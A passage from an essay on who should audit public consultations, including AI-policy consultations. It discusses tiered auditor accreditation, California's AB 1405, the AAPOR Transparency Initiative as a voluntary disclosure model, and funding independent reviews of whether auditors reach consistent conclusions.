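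Small auditors may also notice things that large ones miss. A small French-speaking group could have spent a day or two reading the 154 French texts that Mahajan's audit left out. Under the tiered scheme, people without accreditation could take on limited tasks, with an accredited lead auditor responsible for the whole. Brundage and colleagues would offer extra training to academics, including graduate students, since many already have the technical skills. These measures would let the French-speaking group take part, but the lead auditor could drop its findings from the report, so the group should keep the right to publish them separately.

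Nobody should need accreditation to criticise a consultation using published material. In Canada, Geist, Scassa and Mahajan all did so without asking permission. Even if California regulated consultations, AB 1405's ban on unregistered audits probably wouldn't affect such critics, because it concerns audits of a company's internal controls. A future law could easily be broader. It would be safer to require accreditation only when an auditor needs confidential material, such as raw replies that might identify people, or when the verdict has legal force.

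### Disclosure without a licence

The Transparency Initiative of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) is a lighter model from polling. Pollsters who join disclose how they work, but they do not receive a licence. Consultations are more like polls than company accounts, and a voluntary scheme could start without legislation.

A similar scheme for consultation audits could ask each member to publish who chose and paid it, what material it saw, what the sponsor asked it to change, and who signed the report. That would improve on current AI evaluations, since most of the reports in the *Audit Cards* study didn't say how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Brundage and colleagues also cite research on financial auditing suggesting that when clients pay their auditors directly, publishing the terms may improve the quality of the audit.

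The coin-jar experiments are the main reason for caution, because readers who know about a conflict of interest tend to correct too little for it. A member could also disclose everything and still do poor work. The scheme would probably be enough for a minor consultation that many outsiders can check against published replies. For a consultation that determines what an AI system may refuse to do, or whether a technology becomes legal, readers would also need an inspector who can examine the auditor's files.

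Until such an inspector exists, Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent reviews of the audits already being done. They suggest measuring, among other things, whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. A funder could test this now by giving Canada's published responses to three auditors who have not seen one another's work. The results would show how much three competent readers differ when no sponsor is paying them. An inspector would need to know this before accusing anyone of bias.
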